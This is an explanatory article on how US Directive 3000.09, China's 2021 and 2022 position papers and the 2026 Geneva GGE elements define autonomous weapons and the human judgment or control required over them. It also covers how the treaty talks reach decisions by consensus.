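# Human control over military AI in US and Chinese official policy

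## The official documents and what force each has

Human control over military AI is the principle that people should decide when, where and against whom militaries use force, even when much of the work is automated. The US Defense Department wrote a version of it into policy in 2012. States have debated in Geneva since 2014 whether the principle needs a treaty, and hardly any government now publicly opposes the principle itself.

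The US and Chinese governments use similar official wording. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Thirteen months earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In September 2026, both governments joined a consensus in Geneva on a text about "control and human judgment".

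These lines come from documents that differ in force, although together they suggest that Washington and Beijing agree on the essentials. The directive is a department's instruction to its own staff, the position paper is a foreign ministry's appeal to other countries, and the Geneva text is a list of draft elements that binds nobody. The force of a phrase about human control depends on who issued it, whom it binds and who can rewrite it.

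### What a weapon can do by itself

Autonomy describes particular functions of a weapon, not the weapon as a whole. An attack involves detecting an object, identifying and tracking it, selecting it as a target, deciding to attack, and guiding the munition to it. Software can perform any of these steps. For example, a drone may fly itself but still need a person's approval to fire.

The software need not be AI in the current sense. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles using radar and fixed rules. Machine learning lets a weapon recognise a wider range of things without help, such as a type of vehicle in a crowded street, and not only a fast object heading straight for the ship.

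Specialists describe the human role by its place in this loop. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has picked out, as when a pilot locks a homing missile onto one aircraft and turns away. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, as with Phalanx in its automatic mode. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon does the same but nobody supervises it after launch. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars.

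The phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" appear nowhere in Directive 3000.09, but they match the Defense Department's categories fairly well: semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without such supervision. The phrases are loose, however. By the department's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A human "in the loop" may therefore be choosing among targets the machine has selected. An operator "on the loop" would find it hard to overrule a defensive gun with only two seconds to do so.

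### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, governs every attack whatever the weapon. Three of its rules run through the whole debate:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. A tank on a road is a lawful target and the school bus behind it is not.
- Proportionality: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive next to the military advantage. Bringing down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would break this rule.
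- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the facts change. If an arms depot stands beside a market and the strike can wait, the commander should strike at night, when the stalls are empty.

These rules apply to people and states. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the Geneva talks, lists the points that delegations considered for consensus in 2020. One was that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". An autonomous weapon therefore cannot obey or break the law, and the commander who launches one has to judge beforehand that its attacks will be lawful. This is easier for some rules than for others. Software may learn to tell a tank from a bus, but deciding whether attacking one sniper justifies the damage to a building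 requires a value judgment that depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. The facts can also change after launch, for example if a nearby market fills with civilians.

This is why governments that want no new law still endorse human control. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL and added that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued in November that it is, while a majority of participating governments held that the drafters of the laws of war never had automated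 targeting in mind.

### How the Geneva talks decide things

The forum for that argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The convention contains little besides general provisions and procedure. The restrictions are in separate protocols, such as those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

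Within the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles the work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the name used in Geneva). Any party to the treaty may send a government delegation, and the Red Cross, campaign groups and states outside the treaty attend as observers. The GGE met for ten days a year in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It drafts and recommends but cannot make law. The parties make the decisions at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, held about every five years.

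The parties instructed the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW (2025) restated in its meeting report. This wording leaves the type of instrument open, so states that want a treaty and states that want none can work on the same draft.

Consensus here means that nobody objects. There is no vote, and one determined government can stop a decision, which Løvold calls a de facto veto. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by vote. Løvold reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in one of the Assembly's committees to urge the CCW to advance to negotiations on LAWS. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia, and nine abstained. But an Assembly resolution cannot compel the CCW to act, and three weeks later opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a treaty mandate.

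At the September meeting, Panama suggested getting around this through Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. This would help only partly at best, because the same article requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which was adopted by consensus in 1980.

The consensus rule also shapes the drafting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft as of that December, opens with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any paragraph could therefore be changed or removed until the last evening. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared from a text that had taken three years to draft.

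### Who issued each text, and whom it binds

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy of the US Department of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds every part of the department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. For example, a programme office cannot take certain autonomous weapons into formal development without the approval of three senior officials, although the Deputy Secretary may waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive creates no obligations outside the department, so allies, adversaries and civilians injured by American weapons cannot invoke it.

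The department can also rewrite the directive on its own. No foreign government has to agree, and in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 Congress asked only for notice within 30 days of a change. If a future secretary cancelled the directive, international humanitarian law would still bind American forces, but the department's own standard of human judgment would no longer apply.

The Department of Defense will probably issue a new version of the directive at some point, because its rules require it to reissue directives periodically. Its January 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives that requirement as one reason for the last revision. The 2023 text still stood in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to its definitions. No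 news of a reissue had appeared by early December 2026, though the department could revise a directive without much publicity.

China's Foreign Ministry published the 2021 position paper, which China submitted to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Its recommendations begin with "China calls for the following" and fall under eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. Their subject is nearly always "countries", which "need to" improve the manageability of AI, exercise restraint in research and train operators. The paper mentions no Chinese military office, approval procedure or test. The Foreign Ministry could not impose one, because the People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China has published no rulebook for its military comparable to Directive 3000.09. It may have an internal one, but outsiders cannot check.

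China's position paper is hard to read as a binding promise, although public statements sometimes do bind the government that makes them. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those announcements were about France's own conduct, whereas the position paper describes what countries in general need to do. Beijing can also replace it with another paper whenever it likes. The paper still has diplomatic weight, because other governments can quote it to Chinese delegates and ask why a later position differs.

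The Chinese position paper is therefore best compared with what US diplomats say and submit in Geneva. The US directive is an internal rulebook, so it will always look more exact than a paper written as an appeal to the world. That difference shows how much each government publishes, but it isn't evidence of which military keeps its weapons under tighter control.

"Meaningful human control" has less official standing than either. No treaty in force sets it as a standard for weapons, and the phrase appears in neither Directive 3000.09 nor China's position paper. Campaigners, many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of IHL, promote it. On 18 November 2026, during the Review Conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to "act now" to preserve such control and asked for binding rules, which do not yet exist.

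The GGE adopted a set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. It is the only one of these texts that both the United States and China have accepted. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the preparatory meeting that the elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that the 128 parties "have agreed on the basic elements" for defining these weapons and their use.

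Some states attached conditions when they joined the consensus. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Türkiye joined on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be taken to require constant, direct human control. In Türkiye's view, "must" in the text only restates duties that a given state already has. Türkiye noted that it has never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the modern rules on attacks. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not, although its military accepts distinction, proportionality and precautions as law. On Türkiye's reading, the same "must" could therefore express a treaty duty for China and something less for the United States.

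One government's interpretation does not settle what the text means for the other 127, but Panama, which wants a treaty, agreed that the elements are "of course, not binding". Changing them within the GGE would again require consensus, so the United States and China can each block a stronger or weaker version.

### From 2012 to November 2026

The American policy is older than the Geneva talks, and the Chinese position paper came out between its two versions.

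- November 2012: the Defense Department issued the first Directive 3000.09.
- 2013: the CCW's parties called for informal expert discussions on LAWS, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016.
- 2016: the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which first met in November 2017.
- 2019: the parties endorsed the GGE's guiding principles, eleven short statements on IHL, human responsibility and related points.
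- December 2021: China submitted its position paper. The GGE, meeting the same month, could not agree on how to report its own discussions.
- January 2023: the Defense Department reissued the directive.
- November 2023: the parties asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument.
- September 2026: the GGE adopted the elements.
- November 2026: the Seventh Review Conference gave the GGE a new two-year mandate.

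In November the parties gave the GGE a mandate to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is done. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Jurist cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. China had been brief and noncommittal in September, saying that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate.

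## Which weapons each side's definition covers

A government that promises human control over autonomous weapons also decides which weapons the promise covers, and it can leave many out. Directive 3000.09, for example, does not apply to mines. Its standard of human judgment therefore does not cover a naval mine that lies on the seabed and explodes when it senses a passing ship, even though no person chooses the ship.

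The US, Chinese and GGE definitions serve different purposes. The US Defense Department sorts weapons to decide which internal rules each one must meet. China separates weapons it would ban from weapons it would only regulate. Paragraph 25 of the GGE's 2026 elements describes the full range of weapons a future instrument might cover, while other paragraphs deal with bans and limits. A weapon can therefore meet one of these definitions even if no one has proposed banning it.

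### The American categories

The US Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. It calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

An operator-supervised weapon, which operators can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable, is a kind of autonomous weapon. A ship's gun in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even while a sailor watches it, ready to switch it off.

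An operator can also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, not a type of target such as a model of tank. The directive's examples are a flight of enemy aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of ships. A drone is semi-autonomous if a commander sends it to attack the six tanks parked behind a certain farm, but autonomous if the commander sends it into a valley to attack any T-72 it finds.

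Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether that would be a new selection that a person should make.

A weapon's category also depends on how it is used. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch and attack whatever their seeker detects. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the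 final decision on each target, so in practice the drone is semi-autonomous. However, the department applies the same approval rules to a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as to one that is always autonomous.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and includes "non-kinetic" force as well as bullets and explosives, whereas the mandate of the Geneva talks concerns *lethal* weapons. The directive's standard of human judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which paragraph 25 mostly leaves out.

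The department then lists what the directive does not cover:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed vehicles and aircraft
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Most of these exclusions are unsurprising. A soldier guiding a missile by wire, for example, controls it all the way to the target. Cyber capabilities and mines are harder cases because both can do harm at a time and place that no operator chose. Other rules govern them, but the directive does not apply its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to either, so that phrase does not describe the whole American position on autonomous attack.

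The last exclusion may come to matter most. Software that recommends targets or drafts plans of attack is not obviously a weapon system, and Tan finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps. If a targeting officer approves fifty names an hour from a list drawn up by such software, each missile then fired at those targets is semi-autonomous, because an operator selected its target. But the software did most of the selecting when it drew up the list, and the weapon categories don't cover that stage.

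What the directive covers may soon change. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, Tan reports. That deadline passed no later than the end of October without a public revision.

### China's five characteristics

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China told the Fifth Review Conference that states had to settle definition and scope before they could discuss anything else. It wanted them to separate offensive from defensive uses and lethal from non-lethal ones, but it proposed no test of its own. In a 2018 paper, it proposed one based on five basic characteristics of LAWS.

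China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five and gave them a narrower role. They now described only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which left room for a second class of "acceptable" ones. The characteristics are:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill, and the means to deliver it.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
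- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings, and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

China proposes that states consider a treaty ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon lacking any one of them would fall outside the ban. If each characteristic is either present or absent, the ban covers one of 32 possible combinations. A manufacturer could exempt a weapon by adding a radio off-switch or by freezing its software before launch. China's paper introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", so other characteristics might be added. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban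 further.

Few armies would want a weapon that had all five characteristics. A machine that kills regardless of the target would also attack the troops who launched it, and one that evolves in ways its makers did not expect is hard to fit into a battle plan. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so no commander could lawfully use a weapon with the fourth characteristic, whether or not it had the other four. The second characteristic may also cover fewer weapons than it appears to. If the "task" begins when a crew chooses a search area and launches the weapon, then a human has intervened in nearly every possible attack.

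Under China's description, acceptable weapons must do much more than fail to meet the five conditions. They may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control". They comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and people can suspend them at any time. China proposes that countries regulate these weapons in tiers, with each country deciding on its own measures.

The two classes therefore leave a gap between them. A drone that nobody can recall after launch, but whose software never changes, isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. But it isn't clearly unacceptable either, because it does not evolve. Under the text, a Chinese diplomat could argue either that countries should not use the drone, since it fails the test for acceptable weapons, or that each country may decide for itself, since the drone lies outside the proposed ban.

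### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements

The GGE's description is broader than China's and has more in common with the American one. Its opening sentence, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, 2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology, "operating together" and "capable of" identifying a target, choosing it and attacking it in a way that causes loss of life, with no human operator stepping in.

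Under sub-paragraph (a), a system still fits the description if people only set beforehand the kinds of target it may attack, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Under (b), using a weapon to destroy an object or injure a person without killing anyone does not exclude it. Under (c), states may later revise the description and add or remove types of weapon.

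Since December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had worked from a draft paragraph about systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target", a phrase that doesn't mention death. In August, before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the paragraph "workable and principled" and warned states not to reduce its scope. Several governments came to the session wanting to narrow it, mainly by referring to lethality. On 31 August, the American delegate asked to add "with lethal force", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). India and Israel wanted the same words, and Russia wanted a reference to causing death.

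China's delegate went further, proposing to state that LAWS are "designed to be used to kill people" and are capable of doing so. The delegate said that without such a test, the text might cover weapons that do not belong in the category. Israel and India also favoured a reference to design.

Norway replied that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that soldiers can use for various purposes, not specifically to kill people, so design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". A manufacturer could describe a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon even though there are people in the vehicles. Norway also thought the Chinese test would narrow the definition to anti-personnel weapons. Switzerland added that the test would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

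The argument continued the next day over one word. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Israel and Greece preferred components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets. Britain, with support from Germany, Norway, Japan and Canada among others, wanted "can". This was the same disagreement on a smaller scale, because "can" describes an ability while "to" suggests a purpose.

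The final wording gave each side part of what it wanted. The opening sentence includes loss of life, as the United States and others had asked in different words, but it describes systems "capable of" attacking in this way. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said shortly before the group adopted the text that "capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on these criteria and had not adopted them. The definition therefore covers a drone that could kill a radar crew, even when it strikes a radar with no crew present.

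When the chair invited delegations to speak, only Türkiye did, and it did not contest this reading. China joined the consensus despite losing its main point on paragraph 25. Its concession was limited because the elements are not binding and sub-paragraph (c) lets China raise design purpose again when drafting begins in 2027.

Sari argues that the word "capable" widens the scope in another way. Modern forces link sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and the components used in an attack can change from one strike to the next. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a military weather station whose data is useful but not essential to a missile battery. Without that requirement, Sari suggests, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to one, and might then need a legal review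 as a weapon.

The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one, and the grammar gives him some support because the whole combination, rather than each part, has to be capable of the attack. Sari's point still holds for networks that assemble themselves as they go, since nobody could list the parts of such a "weapon" in advance. The United States and Israel had objected to the earlier term. The American delegate wanted wording to show that the system as a whole, rather than its individual components, identifies targets.

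#### Who picked the target, and when

The exemption for targets that people select was just as contentious. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that soldiers usually define a group by its characteristics. If "all armoured vehicles in this district" counts as a specific group, then the definition doesn't cover a weapon that searches a district for days and selects its own targets. The ICRC had the same concern about "tanks in general".

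China asked the group to delete the sentence in the sub-paragraph that keeps a weapon within the definition when people have set only the kinds of target. It argued that the sentence was vague and might cover ordinary missiles. The chair warned that removing parts of the package would tear the text apart, and the sentence stayed. The United States accepted the substance of the sentence. Its delegate criticized the phrase "characteristics thereof" only as unclear and redundant, and offered wording to show that setting criteria for a target does not take a weapon outside the definition.

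On 4 September the chair defined a "specific group", for the purposes of the text, as one that the personnel have themselves determined, "for example, a particular formation". If they name only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is covered. The American rule in Directive 3000.09 is almost the same. It also uses a particular formation of tanks as an example, and it does not count a type of tank as a group either.

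Brazil was concerned about the delay between assigning a target and attacking it. A crew might assign one specific target to a loitering munition, a circling attack drone such as the Harpy. If the drone then searches for hours or days, the situation around the target may have changed completely. Brazil therefore wanted the exemption to apply only if people also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The United States was open to such a condition and suggested the words "timing of attack".

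China opposed a firm requirement that operators know the moment of engagement in advance. Its delegate said that weapons that are "activated passively" have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know that moment. Mines fit that description. The requirement would bring many weapons that nobody regards as autonomous under the definition. China offered to treat the moment of engagement as one consideration among others, depending on the operational context. The understanding that the chair put on record on 4 September does not mention time.

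### Three weapons under three definitions

The weapon types below show how the definitions differ. For each one, people decide what kind of target it may attack, and the weapon selects the individual target.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Outside the ban; probably acceptable | Probably covered, but states could exclude it later |
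| A loitering munition that searches an area without a data link | Autonomous, without supervision | Outside the ban, but not acceptable either | Covered |
| A drone that keeps learning in the field, with an operator who can recall it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Outside the ban; acceptable if it stays reliable and manageable | Covered |

The gun is the least controversial of the three. The Pentagon exempts such weapons from senior review when they defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The gun does not meet at least three of the five conditions in China's test for unacceptable weapons: the sailor can switch it off, it fires only at objects that behave like a threat, and it does not learn. It should count as acceptable if a sailor with only seconds to react can be said to be able to suspend it "at any time".

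How paragraph 25 applies is less certain. A sailor who watches and does nothing has arguably not intervened. A gun that can shoot down a missile can also shoot down a piloted aircraft, and on the chair's reading that ability is enough. Norway noted that some delegations wanted to keep close-in weapon systems, which include such guns, out of the definition. It saw no harm in including them, since they raise no particular concerns about human control and states can still remove them under sub-paragraph (c).

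The loitering munition shows the gap in China's scheme most clearly. If its crew tells it to attack any air-defence radar within a certain area, as a Harpy's crew might, it counts as autonomous under both the directive and paragraph 25, because the radars are a class and not a particular group. If the crew instead assigned it one known radar battery, the same munition would be semi-autonomous under the directive. Paragraph 25 would no longer cover it either, at least if only the choice of target mattered.

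The munition has at most three of the five characteristics in China's definition. It is lethal, nobody controls it during its search, and nobody can call it back, but it attacks only radars and does not learn. The ban therefore does not cover it, but without a data link it cannot meet China's requirement that people be able to suspend it. China's paper has no clear category for this type of weapon, even though Israel had had the Harpy for about thirty years, since the early 1990s, when China wrote the paper.

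Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed a newer weapon, the V2U, in February 2025. Tan describes it as a loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. It may fall into the same gap, because it would be outside China's ban unless it also learns in the field and kills regardless of target.

The drone's ability to learn matters only under China's definition. The American categories and paragraph 25 are based on what the weapon does without an operator, regardless of whether its software is decades old or updates itself every night. China's test is whether the drone's capabilities grow beyond human expectations, but the paper does not explain whose expectations count or how to measure them. China recognised this problem and invited more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

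If its data link were cut, the drone would have four of the five characteristics: it would be lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable and constantly learning. The proposed treaty would still not ban it as long as it attacked only what it took to be enemy soldiers, because it would not be killing "regardless of" its targets.

### Why China wants a narrow ban

China's ban would cover none of the three weapons, and probably no weapon in service anywhere. This opens China to the criticism that it can support a prohibition in public without restricting its own forces. The American directive also prohibits none of the three, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because the directive was never a proposal for a treaty ban, whereas China presents its five characteristics as the basis for one.

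The GGE's draft prohibitions covered any weapon that met one of their criteria, whereas China's proposal covers only weapons that meet all five of its own. Nigeria's delegate summarised the GGE criteria on 31 August as systems that are inherently indiscriminate, systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and systems that people cannot otherwise use lawfully.

China gives several reasons for starting with a narrow scope. The technology has civilian as well as military uses, so a wider discussion would bring in more objections and make any outcome less likely. Many weapons, such as a reconnaissance drone that flies itself but cannot fire, use autonomy in ways that raise no humanitarian concern. Autonomy can also help forces survive and adapt on the battlefield, so a general ban might weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology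 peacefully. But China's delegate conceded to the GGE in 2026 that too narrow a scope would lead to loopholes.

The precedent that China cites, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is a better argument than any of these. It is also narrow, banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and leaving lawful uses of lasers alone. That wording may also explain China's attachment to the words "designed to". But states gave something up when they banned blinding lasers, because an army might have wanted one, while it is difficult to name an army that would want a machine with all five of China's characteristics.

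The evidence for China's claim that a broad definition would prevent agreement is mixed. In September 2026 the GGE, with China taking part, reached consensus on a description far wider than China's. But that text is not binding, and it left the list of covered weapons open.

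## Human judgment: what the American standard requires

Directive 3000.09 requires every weapon it covers, whether a homing missile or a drone that searches for targets by itself, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines seventeen terms, including "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

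The fullest official explanation of the phrase is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It covers the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version kept the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still relies on the paper to explain "appropriate".

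### The phrase in parts

The standard applies first to designers, who must build weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. A weapon can meet the standard even if an operator later approves a target without looking.

The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, is that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This principle requires personnel to exercise judgment rather than just allowing them to, but it applies only to AI and does not specify which decisions need a person's judgment.

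"Commanders and operators" can include both a sailor at a console with the target on the screen and a commander who gave the order hours earlier from another country. The directive does not require both to consider each attack, so the commander's decision may be the only one.

The American standard requires human judgment over the use of force, not over each movement of the weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes this as involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" the military will employ the weapon. Suppose an officer fires a radar-seeking missile at an air-defence site this morning because bombers will pass it at noon. The officer has made all four decisions, even though the missile works out its own course.

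The "appropriate" level of human judgment varies with context, and the United States told the GGE that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level." The level can differ between weapons, between land and sea, and even between functions of one weapon. On a warship, for example, a computer may aim the gun while a person decides when to switch on its automatic mode.

The paper adds that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. Its examples are Phalanx and two larger air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It predicts more such cases as engineers improve autonomous functions. The standard can therefore come to require less human involvement without any change to its wording.

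This vagueness is intentional. Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Tan's own list of relevant factors includes the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The 2018 paper argues that a person can have either control or judgment without the other, although people often treat the two words as synonyms. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, only "reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends.

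In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The system had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had little time to decide whether to fire. Human control over the launch did not prevent the mistake. The United States mentions Patriot's accidental shoot-downs of friendly aircraft in its paper and concludes that better training and adherence to established procedures could prevent such mistakes.

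Judgment without control is already familiar in military practice. A gunner cannot steer an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, but a person still decided to fire. The paper also describes a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

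The paper concludes from such cases that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The aim is for force to carry out the intentions of the people who use it, and automation can help. A Javelin missile homes in on the tank its operator picked, whereas an unguided rocket may hit a nearby house. Automation can also take over routine tasks, giving an operator more time to understand the situation.

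The argument is right that control does not guarantee judgment, as the button-presser example shows, but it does not establish that judgment is enough without control. A commander may make a sound decision at noon to attack a building, then learn at one o'clock that a clinic has moved into it. That knowledge cannot prevent the attack if nobody can redirect or stop the weapon. The US paper partly addresses this problem by counting an attack on an authorised target as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

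The claim about saved time depends on whether armies give their officers longer to think about each target or ask them to approve more targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the danger of speed at a hearing in Washington on 16 September.

Directive 3000.09 offers some protection against reflexive approval. It requires controls that trained operators can easily understand and that clearly show what the person has to do and what the system will do. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of approvals per hour. It also does not clearly cover software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.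 If the Pentagon adopted that proposal, the standard of human judgment would apply to the software that draws up the target list as well as to the missile.

### One attack, from order to impact

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains the standard through imagined attacks. Horowitz's office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023. In one of the examples, a pilot fires a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting in airspace where jamming has cut all communications. The attack runs as follows:

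1. A commander authorises the use of force. This is the first human judgment, and the broadest. The commander has to consider, for instance, whether airliners still use the area.
2. The pilot launches the missile. This is the second judgment, about this moment and this piece of sky.
3. The missile switches on its seeker and looks for a target with image-recognition software. No person takes part.
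4. The missile steers itself into the target it has identified. No person can overrule it.

People exercise judgment only in the first half of the attack. Horowitz considers that enough, because an accountable person has authorised both the force and the weapon, as with the radar-guided missiles that fighters already carry. On this view, the new missile differs only in having a smarter seeker. But the comparison is closest when the pilot has already chosen an aircraft to attack. If the missile identifies which of several aircraft is the enemy, it also takes over a task that the pilot used to perform.

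The United States holds that a decision made before launch can cover a choice the weapon makes later, and that the machine need not make legal assessments, as long as people limit what it can do. For example, they might program a weapon to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole complex is a lawful target, using the weapon resembles firing artillery at an area, and the commander's main task is to draw the boundary correctly. People could instead give the weapon a sensor for a signal that civilian objects rarely emit, such as the frequencies of a military radar.

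These methods depend on the situation staying much as the commander expected. A radar signal does not show whether civilians are sheltering beside the antenna, so the commander still has to weigh the likely civilian harm in advance, and that assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches.

For this reason the directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from an operator. In Horowitz's example of jammed airspace, the missile could not reach an operator, so it would then have to break off. The 2012 version of the directive limited only the time, and the 2023 version added the area and other constraints.

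In a harder example, Horowitz imagines drone aircraft ordered to find and destroy enemy bombers in an active war zone. A commander authorises the mission, and the drones then identify the bombers and fire the missiles themselves, without the pilot's decision at step two. In Horowitz's view, the commander's order still supplies the required judgment, and the commander is accountable for the result.

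An autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could meet far more kinds of targets and circumstances than an aircraft. Horowitz expects people would have to supervise it closely and give it narrower missions. Autonomy is generally easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Almost anything shaped like a bomber at high altitude over an ocean is a bomber, but a man in a town with a long object on his shoulder may be carrying a rocket launcher or a length of pipe.

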